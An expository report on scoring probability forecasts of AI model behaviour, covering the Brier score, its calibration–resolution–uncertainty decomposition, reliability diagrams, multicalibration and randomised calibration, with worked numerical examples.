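# Calibration and resolution in forecasts of how AI systems behave

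## What the Brier score measures, and its three parts

Calibration and resolution are properties of a record of probability forecasts. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance occur. They have resolution when the forecaster gives different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Meteorologists worked out both ideas for rain forecasts, and both now matter to people who make numerical forecasts of how an AI model will behave.

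A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. Suppose forecaster A is given 100 yes/no questions about what an unreleased language model will do. A has seen enough earlier models to know that about 30% of such questions come out "yes", so A answers 0.3 to every one. If thirty do come out "yes", A's calibration is perfect. But the forecasts don't help anyone tell which behaviours to prepare for, because A gave the same probability to those that happened and those that didn't. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, imagine a weather forecaster who gives the same probability of rain every day, and call him "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows how often it rains.

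Forecasts about models differ in what counts as an outcome. Some predict a single answer, such as whether the model will refuse a given request. The outcome is known as soon as someone runs the model, but many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even an ideal forecaster might have to say 0.7. Others predict how often the model will misbehave in use, such as how many conversations in a million will contain a false claim to have finished a task. Such a rate gives every conversation the same probability, so it is no more help than forecaster A in telling one conversation from another. A developer who forecasts separate rates for twenty kinds of misbehaviour can still show that she knows which kinds are common. Other forecasts predict whether a model's successor will show some behaviour, and their outcomes come slowly because each release supplies only one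 per behaviour. All these forecasts produce a forecast record, which is a set of probabilities stated in advance, each paired with what then happened.

### The score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, in a field that had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One trouble was that a bad grading scheme changes the forecasts. A forecaster who knows the scheme may find it easier to work out which answer will score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives nobody a reason to do this. Code each outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all cases:

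Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong. One who assigns 0.5 to every case scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Forecaster A was off by 0.7 on each of the 30 cases that occurred, a squared error of 0.49, and by 0.3 on each of the other 70, a squared error of 0.09. The squared errors total 14.7 + 6.3 = 21, so A's Brier score over the 100 cases is 21/100 = 0.21.

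Brier's scores are twice as high as today's because he counted the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain". In his worked example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, which is double A's 0.21. A constant 0.2 scores 0.44. Brier liked this small gap because it gives some credit to a forecaster who recognises that the period will be wetter than usual, even if he can't tell one day in it from another. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a psychologist's review of these methods, makes a related point about loans. A banker and a layperson might each forecast defaults with a single constant, but the banker's would be much nearer the truth. So A does know something, namely the event's overall frequency, or base rate.

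The reason nobody gains by shading a forecast takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states x. The score he expects is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (x − q)² is smallest when x equals q, so he expects the best score when he states what he believes. A score with this property is called proper. Someone who believes 0.6 but says 1 to look decisive expects a score of 0.40, instead of the 0.24 he would expect from saying 0.6.

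### Deriving the three parts

A single Brier score can't show whether a forecaster lacks information or assigns poorly calibrated probabilities. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three terms, which measure the uncertainty in the events, the calibration of the forecasts, and their resolution. Murphy's proof is long, so the one below uses an earlier two-part split that the meteorologist Sanders published in 1963 and Yates describes.

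Forecaster B knows more than A. On the same 100 questions, B assigns a probability of 0.6 to 40 events, of which 24 occur, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 occur.

Start by grouping the cases by the probability the forecaster stated. Group k has nₖ cases, a stated probability pₖ and an observed frequency fₖ. Within the group, a share fₖ of the cases occurred and each of those costs (1 − pₖ)². The rest cost pₖ² each. The average cost in the group is therefore

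fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

which is the algebra of the honest forecaster again, with the observed frequency where his belief stood. Now average over the groups, giving each its share of the cases:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum of the (pₖ − fₖ)² terms is the calibration error, which is zero only when every stated probability equals the frequency observed in its group. The sum of the fₖ(1 − fₖ) terms is the refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within the groups. For B, the calibration error is zero and the refinement score is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15.

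Only outcomes appear in the refinement score, but Yates points out that it still depends on the forecaster, who decided which cases went into which group. The score falls to zero when every group contains only events or only non-events.

One more step gives Murphy's version. Write b for the base rate. A forecaster who does no sorting has one big group, and the refinement score is then b(1 − b), the variance of the outcomes. Murphy's name for this is uncertainty. Sorting lowers the refinement score below that ceiling by exactly the amount by which the group frequencies spread out around the base rate:

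Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ) = b(1 − b) − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

To check it, note that the weighted average of the fₖ is b. The left side is then b − Σ (nₖ/N)fₖ², and the sum on the right is Σ (nₖ/N)fₖ² − b². Taking that from b − b² leaves the left side. The sum of (fₖ − b)² terms is the resolution, and putting everything together,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

B's resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. So B scores 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15, which equals the mean of the 100 squared errors.

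The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, and it can outweigh the other two terms when people compare scores across different sets of questions. Yates gives an example of two doctors who score 0.13 and 0.23. The first has the better score, but only 10% of that doctor's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. Subtracting these shows that the first doctor did 0.04 worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, while the second did slightly better than one.

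### What the parts do with bad labels

Two more forecasters, C and D, sort the hundred questions into the same two groups as B but assign them different probabilities. C rounds B's probabilities, forecasting 1 for the group of 40 and 0 for the group of 60. D swaps them, forecasting 0.1 for the 40 questions, where 24 events occur, and 0.6 for the 60, where 6 occur.

| Forecaster | States | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
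|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.6 on 40, 0.1 on 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 on 40, 0 on 60 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.1 on 40, 0.6 on 60 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Surprisingly, C scores worse than A, who gave no information about any particular case. C is right on 78 of the 100 questions, while always saying "no" would be right on 70. But each of C's 22 mistakes adds a full point to the total squared error. C's calibration error raises the score by 0.07, and sorting the cases lowers it by only 0.06.

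A's row shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. D's row shows that resolution doesn't depend on what the labels are. D's forecasts are terrible at face value, worse than saying 0.5 every time, yet D has separated the likely cases from the unlikely ones as well as B has. Yates gives the example of a market analyst. Prices always rise when the analyst gives a rise a 20% chance and never rise when he gives it 70%, so an investor who noticed could make a lot of money by buying on 20 and selling on 70. Yates adds that one could compute resolution even if the forecaster used categories such as "red" and "green" instead of numbers. The labels do have to differ, though. If D had sorted the cases in his head and then said 0.3 for both groups, the groups would have merged and D's forecasts would have been the same as A's.

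Recalibration fixes C and D by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it. For C, 1 becomes 0.6 and 0 becomes 0.1, which turns C into B. Recalibration also turns D into B. It doesn't change A, whose 0.3 already matches the observed frequency. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always fix calibration and can't improve resolution. DeGroot and Fienberg prove something close to the first part of that rule. They show that, under any strictly proper score, someone with no other information can outscore a miscalibrated forecaster by relabelling his probabilities.

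Recalibration also gives the easiest way to compute the three parts, and perhaps to remember them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the parts can be computed from three Brier scores: those of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and a constant forecast of the base rate.

- Calibration error is the issued score minus the recalibrated score.
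- Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score.
- Uncertainty is the base-rate score.

For D, the three parts are 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, and 0.21. Siegert's form also works for scores other than Brier's, and it makes clear that the recalibrated forecasts use hindsight, since the forecaster couldn't have known the 0.6 and the 0.1 until the outcomes were in. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that with few forecasts, the recalibrated score looks better than recalibration could achieve.

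The sources disagree about whether calibration and resolution are independent. Zhu and Ebert say they are, while Yates says they are not and shows that the algebra ties them together. Each is partly right. Relabelling B's forecasts to get C or D changes the calibration error but not the resolution. But suppose a forecaster uses B's labels without B's knowledge, saying 0.6 on 40 cases picked at random and 0.1 on the other 60, and the event occurs in 30% of each group. Resolution drops to 0, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.06, and the score is 0.27. A forecaster who can no longer tell cases apart but keeps giving the same probabilities therefore becomes badly calibrated too. To stay calibrated, the forecaster has to notice the loss and move towards the base rate, as A does.

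Resolution also hides differences between forecasters, because it reduces the whole pattern of sorting to one variance. Suppose a forecaster says 0.5 on 60 of the hundred questions, of which 30 occur, and 0 on the other 40, of which none do. The calibration error is 0, the resolution is 0.06 and the score is 0.15, the same as for B. But the two forecasters are useful for different decisions. A developer who will rewrite the training data only for behaviours with a better than 55% chance of appearing would select 40 using B's forecasts and none using the other forecaster's. A developer who wants to skip testing wherever the risk is under 5% could skip none using B's forecasts and 40 using the other forecaster's. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, notes of its own data that two sets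 of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions.

DeGroot and Fienberg have a stricter comparison that doesn't hide this. Among well-calibrated forecasters, one is at least as refined as another if someone could generate the second's forecasts by randomly scrambling the first's, with no further knowledge of the world. B is more refined than A, because anyone who has B's forecasts can ignore them and always say 0.3. Every well-calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as A, and the one who says only 0 and 1 and is always right is more refined than any other. B and the 0.5-and-0 forecaster aren't comparable in this sense, because neither's forecasts can be generated from the other's. Refinement often gives no answer, and one use DeGroot and Fienberg see for proper scores is to give a full ranking where refinement gives only a partial one.

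### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show this. It plots each group of forecasts as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal.

On the diagram, the calibration error is the sum of the points' squared vertical distances from the diagonal, each weighted by the number of forecasts in its group. Resolution is the same sum with distances measured from a horizontal line at the base rate. A has a single point at (0.3, 0.3), where the two lines cross, so its calibration error and resolution are both zero. B has two points on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1). C's points are at the same heights but moved sideways to the edges of the diagram, and D's are at the same heights with their horizontal positions swapped. Resolution depends only on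 the points' heights, so moving them sideways doesn't change it.

D's line slopes down and B's slopes up, but their resolution is equal, so resolution can't be judged from the slope of the curve. Yates complains that some well-known psychologists had suggested otherwise. Part of the trouble may be that people only check whether the points lie on the diagonal. The plot can also mislead if it doesn't show how many forecasts each point represents. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also needs to know how often the forecaster used each category. A forecaster who says 0.3 on 98 cases, 0.9 on one and 0.1 on another may get three good-looking points on the plot and still have almost no resolution.

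*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) draws the diagram from a table of 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29% (23%), and after 8 of the 15 between 40% and 49% (53%). Most points are slightly above the diagonal, so the forecaster somewhat underestimated the chance of rain.

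Hallenbeck's ranges raise a difficulty that the four forecasters avoid by using only one or two numbers each. When forecasters give probabilities as fine as 0.43 and 0.47, hardly any groups contain more than one case, so analysts group nearby values into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that Murphy's identity is exact when each distinct probability has its own group, but that binning requires two more terms, the variance of the forecasts within each bin and the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within it.

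Suppose B had split the 40 likely cases further, saying 0.7 on 20 of them, of which 14 occur, and 0.5 on the other 20, of which 10 occur. Grouping the forecasts by issued value gives a score of 0.146 and a resolution of 0.064. If the 0.5s and 0.7s share one bin with an average of 0.6, the three parts add up to 0.15, which was B's score before the split. The 0.004 difference from the actual score is the within-bin covariance term (0.008) minus the within-bin variance (0.004). For 4,928 forecasts of whether Pacific sea temperatures would be above normal, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three parts overshot the true score of 0.19 by up to 25% when they used only a few bins. They suggest adding the two extra terms to resolution, since no one-to-one relabelling can easily remove them. Siegert's three-score method instead leaves them in the calibration error. Two analysts can therefore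 correctly report different resolution for the same forecasts and bins, so it is worth checking which method each paper used before comparing their figures.

### The rival names

The terms are inconsistent, mostly for historical reasons, and "reliability" is the most confusing. Murphy used it for what this report calls calibration error, so in his work and most of meteorology since, a reliability of 0 is perfect and a high one is bad. In machine learning, Silva Filho and colleagues treat "reliability" as one of many words for good calibration, so high reliability is good. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* follows Murphy. One group of its participants saw a cautious AI's probabilities during practice, and their reliability improved from about 0.063 to 0.041. "Validity" is an older word for calibration. Yates calls the calibration error "reliability-in-the-small" to distinguish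 it from "reliability-in-the-large", which is the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate. C also has some reliability-in-the-large, since its average forecast is 0.4 and the base rate is 0.3.

"Resolution" has had two meanings. Sanders used it for what this report calls the refinement score, where lower is better, and Murphy used it for the reduction that sorting brings, where higher is better. Both measure the same skill. For B, Sanders's resolution is 0.15 and Murphy's is 0.06, and they add up to the uncertainty of 0.21. "Discrimination" is a looser word for that skill, which Murphy's resolution measures within the Brier score.

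"Refinement" comes from DeGroot and Fienberg, and it catches people out because a more refined forecaster has a lower refinement score.

"Sharpness" once meant how well a forecaster told cases apart, much as "resolution" does now. Statisticians today mostly use it for how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes/no questions means how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 1. Anyone can compute this before the outcomes are known. By this measure, C is the sharpest of the four forecasters but no better than B at telling cases apart. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the stated probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so their variance is the resolution and the distinction disappears. Otherwise, sharpness measures only how confident the forecasts are, and outcomes are needed to check whether that confidence is justified.

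## The case for requiring calibration first

People usually want a forecast of a model's behaviour because they have to make a decision before the behaviour appears. A developer may have to decide whether to add a safeguard to a new model, such as a filter that checks its answers, with only a number like 2% to go on. One view is that, for the forecast to be trustworthy, this number must match the observed frequency before any other quality counts, because she will act on the number.

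### What a wrong number costs

Suppose the safeguard costs 1 per case and always prevents a harm that costs 20. If the harm has probability p, going without the safeguard costs 20p on average, so the safeguard is worth using when p is above 5%. Silva Filho and colleagues give the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In this example, a false alarm wastes 1 and a miss costs 19 more than using the safeguard would have, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

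Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance of harm for a kind of case in which it occurs 10% of the time. The developer skips the safeguard and loses 2 per case on average instead of 1. Her arithmetic is correct, and she would make the same choice again given the same forecast.

The Brier score is a poor guide to this damage. Forecasting 2% when the frequency is 10% gives a calibration error of only 0.0064. Forecasting 60% when the frequency is 90% gives 0.09, about fourteen times as much, but does this developer no harm because she buys the safeguard either way. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) therefore measures miscalibration by the most payoff people can lose by trusting the forecasts, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds that such a measure is useful only if people can estimate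 it from a small sample.

If forecasts are calibrated, a user who has no other information can't do better than to act as if they were true. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) traces this result to Foster and Vohra in 1997, and *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) restates it as a formal proposition. The result holds because the event occurs with frequency p among the cases that receive the forecast p, so the action that is best for a probability of p is also best on average for those cases. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) splits the benefit into "no surprises", meaning that the user's average loss is what she expected from the forecasts, and "no regrets", meaning that no other way of turning those forecasts into actions would have lost less.

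The table shows the total cost over the hundred questions for someone who takes the forecasts at face value, for each of the four forecasters from the worked example. The harm still costs 20. The safeguard costs 5 in the first case (threshold 25%) and 1 in the second (threshold 5%).

| Forecaster | Expects to pay, safeguard at 5 | Pays | Expects to pay, safeguard at 1 | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
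| A (always 0.3) | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| B (0.6 and 0.1, correct) | 320 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| C (rounds B to 1 and 0) | 200 | 320 | 40 | 160 |
| D (swaps B's labels) | 380 | 780 | 100 | 100 |

When the safeguard costs 5, D's user buys it for the 60 safer questions and skips it for the 40 where the harm occurs 24 times. She pays 780, but would have paid only 600 if she had never bought it. D sorted the questions as well as B did, but for a user who reads the numbers as probabilities, D's forecasts are worse than having no forecasts. Recalibration would fix this. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes how a user who has seen enough forecasts and outcomes can recalibrate them herself, by working out that a forecaster's 0.4 really means 0.2. A developer with a handful of forecasts about an unreleased model can't recalibrate them this way.

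C's user pays the same as B's when the safeguard costs 5, and 60 more when it costs 1. The damage from C's labels therefore depends on who uses them, and a forecaster rarely knows what every user's safeguard costs. Users could learn a separate decision rule for C's numbers, but as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, they would have to relearn it whenever the costs changed, whereas one recalibration serves every user. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a compromise in which the forecaster calibrates for a stated set of loss functions and each user checks whether the set includes theirs. C would fail even if the set contained only the loss function for a safeguard costing 5, because the definition requires that users can work out their losses in advance, and C's user expects to pay 200 but pays 320.

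B saves nothing for the user with the cheap safeguard, because both of its labels are above 5%. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be more valuable to some users than to others. So the argument so far shows that calibrated forecasts are safe to act on, but not that they are worth having.

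### Dawid's well-calibrated forecaster

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration over a long, ideally infinite, sequence of days. For every probability the forecaster keeps using, the frequency of the event only has to match that probability in the long run. Dawid reports that people have often treated calibration as a "minimal desirable property" of forecasts.

The criterion doesn't need a "true" probability of rain for a given day. An earlier proposal defined that probability as the frequency of rain on days that were alike in every relevant respect, and Dawid doubted that different forecasters would agree on which days those were. Avoiding the need for a true probability also helps with forecasts about AI models, since a developer releases each model once and nobody can rerun the release under constant conditions. *The calibration question* (1984) objects that a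 long-run frequency is irrelevant to the probability of any single event. But the decision argument doesn't depend on single events, because a developer who makes many such decisions bears the average loss.

Dawid's main result is that a forecaster must be certain he will be well calibrated in the long run if his beliefs obey the laws of probability and he learns each outcome before making the next forecast. The same holds for any infinite subset of days, as long as each day is chosen using only information available the day before. Without that condition, one could pick only the dry days, and almost any rain forecaster would look badly calibrated.

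Dawid found this troubling, because such a forecaster has to dismiss any evidence against himself. If 80% of daily temperatures came out above his stated medians, he would have to call it a fluke. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as those of a statistical system, and revise them when they turn out to be poorly calibrated, even though this breaks the rules of coherent belief. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane complained that the paper was vague about what finite run of outcomes should persuade him that he was miscalibrated.

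Oakes (1985) showed that a forecaster's certainty of being calibrated does not guarantee calibration. For any set of forecasting beliefs, one can construct weather for which the forecasts are miscalibrated. For example, if the probability of rain is 0.5 higher than the forecast whenever the forecast is 0.5 or below, and one minus the forecast otherwise, it rains on 80% of the days given a 30% forecast and on 10% of the days given a 90% forecast. This helps the case for calibration, because passing a test is evidence only if one could have failed it. However, forecasters who may randomise can pass without knowing anything about the weather.

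### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

If we require calibration first, we need a second criterion to choose among the forecasters who pass. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose sharpness in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. For a quantity such as wind speed, the sharpest forecaster is the one who gives the narrowest ranges.

Their simulation of 10,000 forecasts shows why the second step matters. Each time, the computer draws a mean at random and then draws an outcome around it. An informed forecaster knows the mean. An uninformed one, the counterpart of A, ignores it and always states the overall distribution of outcomes. The ranges that should contain 90% of outcomes contained 90.0% for the informed forecaster and 90.7% for the uninformed one. For two deliberately flawed forecasters, the figures were 90.1% and 89.5%. The usual graphical check for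 calibration didn't distinguish the four either. But the informed forecaster's ranges were 3.29 wide on average, compared with 4.65 for the uninformed forecaster's.

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, also puts the principle in terms of events with a stated probability. For yes/no questions, sharpness and resolution are the same when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the rule is to pick the calibrated forecaster with the highest resolution. Of the four forecasters, that is B. Picking the sharpest without checking calibration would select C, whose confidence is unjustified.

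Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to making ideal forecasts. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, complained that they never defined "calibration" or "ideal forecast" generally enough. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves a narrower result for events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Of all the forecasts one could make from a forecaster's numbers alone, the recalibrated ones have the best expected score under any strictly proper score. So requiring calibration never loses information. But Bröcker adds that when forecasters are miscalibrated, the less informed one may get the better score.

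This matters because few records are perfectly calibrated. If B had said 0.65 instead of 0.6 for the 40 likely questions, B's Brier score would have risen from 0.15 to 0.151, and a strict reading of the rule would have preferred A, even though A scores 0.21. So in practice someone has to choose a tolerance for the rule.

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) describes a method that spreads forecasts as widely as possible while keeping the probability that they are calibrated, given the outcomes, at or above a minimum the user sets. For hockey games, lowering that minimum from 99% to 95% widened the range of forecast home-win probabilities from 26–78% to 10–91%. The method only changes the probabilities assigned to the games, so the wider range separates likely wins from unlikely ones no better than the narrower one did. Sharpness, the spread of the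 forecasts, is therefore no longer a good stand-in for resolution once the calibration requirement is loose.

### The base-rate forecaster passes

A is calibrated too. Dawid concedes that someone who always states the long-run frequency of rain meets his criterion. The sharpness rule ranks A below B, but if no forecaster like B is available, it ranks no one above A. The decision argument doesn't help much either, because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, it assumes that the user knows no more than the forecaster. A's user pays 500 for the more expensive safeguard. If she could see which questions were risky herself, she would pay 320, so following the calibrated forecast would be a mistake.

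*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in lending. A bank could assign every member of a community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. Its forecasts would be calibrated for that community, but the members most likely to repay would lose out because their forecasts would be too low. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated, within a tolerance, for every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap.

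Suppose the 40 questions with a rate of 0.6 concern long tasks, and the 60 with a rate of 0.1 concern short ones. A's 0.3 is too low by 0.3 for the long tasks and too high by 0.2 for the short ones, so A fails. The calibration error within the two groups is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.06. This equals B's resolution because both sums measure how far the group frequencies are from the base rate. Splitting the cases turns the resolution A lacked into calibration error. This is the best reply to the objection, since requiring calibration within the right groups already requires resolution between them.

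Dawid described a version of this idea in 1982. He imagined a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same chance of rain and updates his estimate of that chance as he goes. His forecasts settle on the overall frequency of rain, so they pass the calibration test. But if rain tends to come in spells, then on days that follow a rainy day it will rain more often than he forecasts.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to build forecasts that meet their standard. They start with any forecasts, look for a group in which the outcome's frequency among cases given the same probability differs noticeably from that probability, correct those forecasts, and repeat until no such group is left. The number of cases their proof requires grows slowly with the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles it. Halving the tolerated error, however, multiplies it by about 45,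 and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by almost 3. The corrections barely reduce accuracy.

The groups have to be ones that people could have picked out beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and a 0.2 chance for each of the same days in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecaster was too pessimistic about the two sunny days. She is right, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days those would be. If groups like "the days that turned out sunny" counted, only a perfect forecaster could pass.

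### Who chooses the groups

A failed because the split separated questions on which the model behaved differently. If an auditor had instead divided the questions into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, and 15 of the 50 in each half had come out "yes", A would have passed. So the strictness of the test depends on how much the auditor knows about what drives the model's behaviour.

One could try to avoid the choice by testing a huge collection of groups, such as every group that a short computer program can define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in the worst case this is as hard as finding a rule in the collection that predicts the outcomes even slightly better than chance, which is a well-known learning problem. Searching for the groups in which a forecaster fails is therefore about as hard as learning the subject. Because multicalibration can overlook groups that nobody listed,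 *Clustered Calibration* (2025) instead tries to find groups that the forecasting system has learned to distinguish. That can help when the system has learned a distinction that its forecasts don't yet use, but presumably not when it has missed the distinction.

Even with a good list of groups, a single case belongs to many of them. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of Emily, a white 20-year-old woman who receives a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among white people with that score, 80% have the outcome, and so do 80% of 20-year-olds, so the score looks calibrated. But the rate is 67.5% among women and 70% among white 20-year-old women. A decision-maker who acts when the risk is above 75% would treat Emily differently depending on which group they used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu cites Alan Hájek's view that the prospects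 for a theory of the right groups are dim. Hu is concerned with fairness to individuals, but a request to an AI model also belongs to many groups, defined by language, topic, length and so on.

Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his strong calibration criterion must eventually agree if they use the same information. If the information changes, the correct probabilities change too. With limited data, even fixed information doesn't determine a single answer. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) notes that several equally accurate sets of multicalibrated forecasts can disagree about individual cases.

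Hu goes further, arguing that someone with a method for finding the right group for every case could look up that group's frequency and would have no use for a guarantee of calibration. This is a strong objection to the claim that calibration within groups settles what a score means for an individual. It is a weaker objection to using the groups as a test, because it takes less knowledge to name a group than to know its frequency. An auditor who suspects that long tasks are riskier doesn't need to know that the rates are 0.6 and 0.1, since she can estimate them from the outcomes. But she does need to suspect the difference and be able to tell long tasks from short ones before anyone runs the model.

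The auditor should also be someone other than the forecaster. If B chose the groups, B would naturally group the tasks by length and pass the audit. But suppose the model uses a web browser in 20 of the 40 long tasks, and the rate is 0.7 in those tasks and 0.5 in the other 20. B's forecast of 0.6 would be wrong for both groups, and only someone who knows something about the model that B doesn't would think to check.

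## The case for requiring resolution first

The auditor who exposes the weakness in B's forecasts knows something about web browsing that B doesn't, and she shows it by splitting a group of cases that B had treated as one. A rival view of trustworthy forecasts holds that people show knowledge of a subject, as the auditor does, by how they sort cases, since anyone can correct the numbers for each group once the outcomes are known. The main support for this view is a theorem that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of yes/no outcomes without knowing anything about what produces them.

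### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, much as in Oakes's example, because the opponent can work out his next forecast and contradict it. If the forecaster chooses between numbers at random, the opponent can't know which one to contradict. Foster and Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can get as close to perfect calibration as he likes in the long run, whatever the outcomes. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the technical report.

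Hart's own proof starts with a forecaster who knows Nature's strategy, including the odds of any random choices Nature makes. He therefore knows the chance of the event each time and can state it, rounded to the nearest allowed number. With ten allowed numbers (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), rounding puts him off by at most 0.05, and if he uses a number often enough, luck adds at most another 0.05. So for every strategy of Nature there is a reply that keeps the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies within 0.1. By the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite two-person games, a player who has a good enough reply to each of his opponent's strategies also has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. So the forecaster can guarantee an expected gap of at most 0.1 without knowing what Nature will do. Hart shows that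 1,000 forecasts are enough for this, and that N³ forecasts are enough for a gap of 1/N.

The proof doesn't specify the strategy. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives one that only randomises between two neighbouring numbers, so "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast". Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021) simplifies it further. The forecaster fixes a list of allowed numbers, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For each number he tracks the "excess", which is how often the event has occurred when he forecast that number, minus the number. If some number has an excess of zero, he forecasts it. A number he has never used counts as having zero excess, so he begins by using each one once. If no excess is zero, the excess at 0 must be positive, because it can't be negative, and the excess at 1 must be negative,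 because it can't be positive. Somewhere up the list, then, a number with a positive excess is followed by one with a negative excess. He takes the first such pair and picks between the two at random, giving each a probability proportional to the size of the other's excess.

Suppose he does this for questions about an AI model he has never heard of. The first five answers are yes after 0, no after 0.25, no after 0.5, yes after 0.75 and no after 1, so the excesses are +1, −0.25, −0.5, +0.25 and −1. The next five questions might go like this:

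| Question | He picks between | He says | Answer | Record of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 (probability 0.20) and 0.25 (0.80) | 0.25 | yes | 1 of 2, excess +0.25 |
| 7 | 0.25 (0.67) and 0.5 (0.33) | 0.25 | no | 1 of 3, excess +0.08 |
| 8 | 0.25 (0.86) and 0.5 (0.14) | 0.25 | no | 1 of 4, excess 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 only | 0.25 | yes | 2 of 5, excess +0.15 |
| 10 | 0.25 (0.77) and 0.5 (0.23) | 0.5 | yes | 1 of 2, excess 0 |

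By question 7, the event has happened more than 25% of the time when he said 0.25 and less than 50% of the time when he said 0.5. A "yes" makes his record worse if he has said 0.25 and better if he has said 0.5, and a "no" does the reverse. Foster and Hart measure this effect by multiplying the number's past excess by the new miss, meaning the outcome minus the number. With the probabilities in the table, the expected product is 0.04 whether the answer is yes or no, so Nature gains nothing by choosing. The 0.04 comes from the 0.25 spacing between the two numbers, and it shrinks as the list gets finer. In the long run the average gap is at most half the spacing, which is 0.125 here and 0.005 for a forecaster who uses hundredths.

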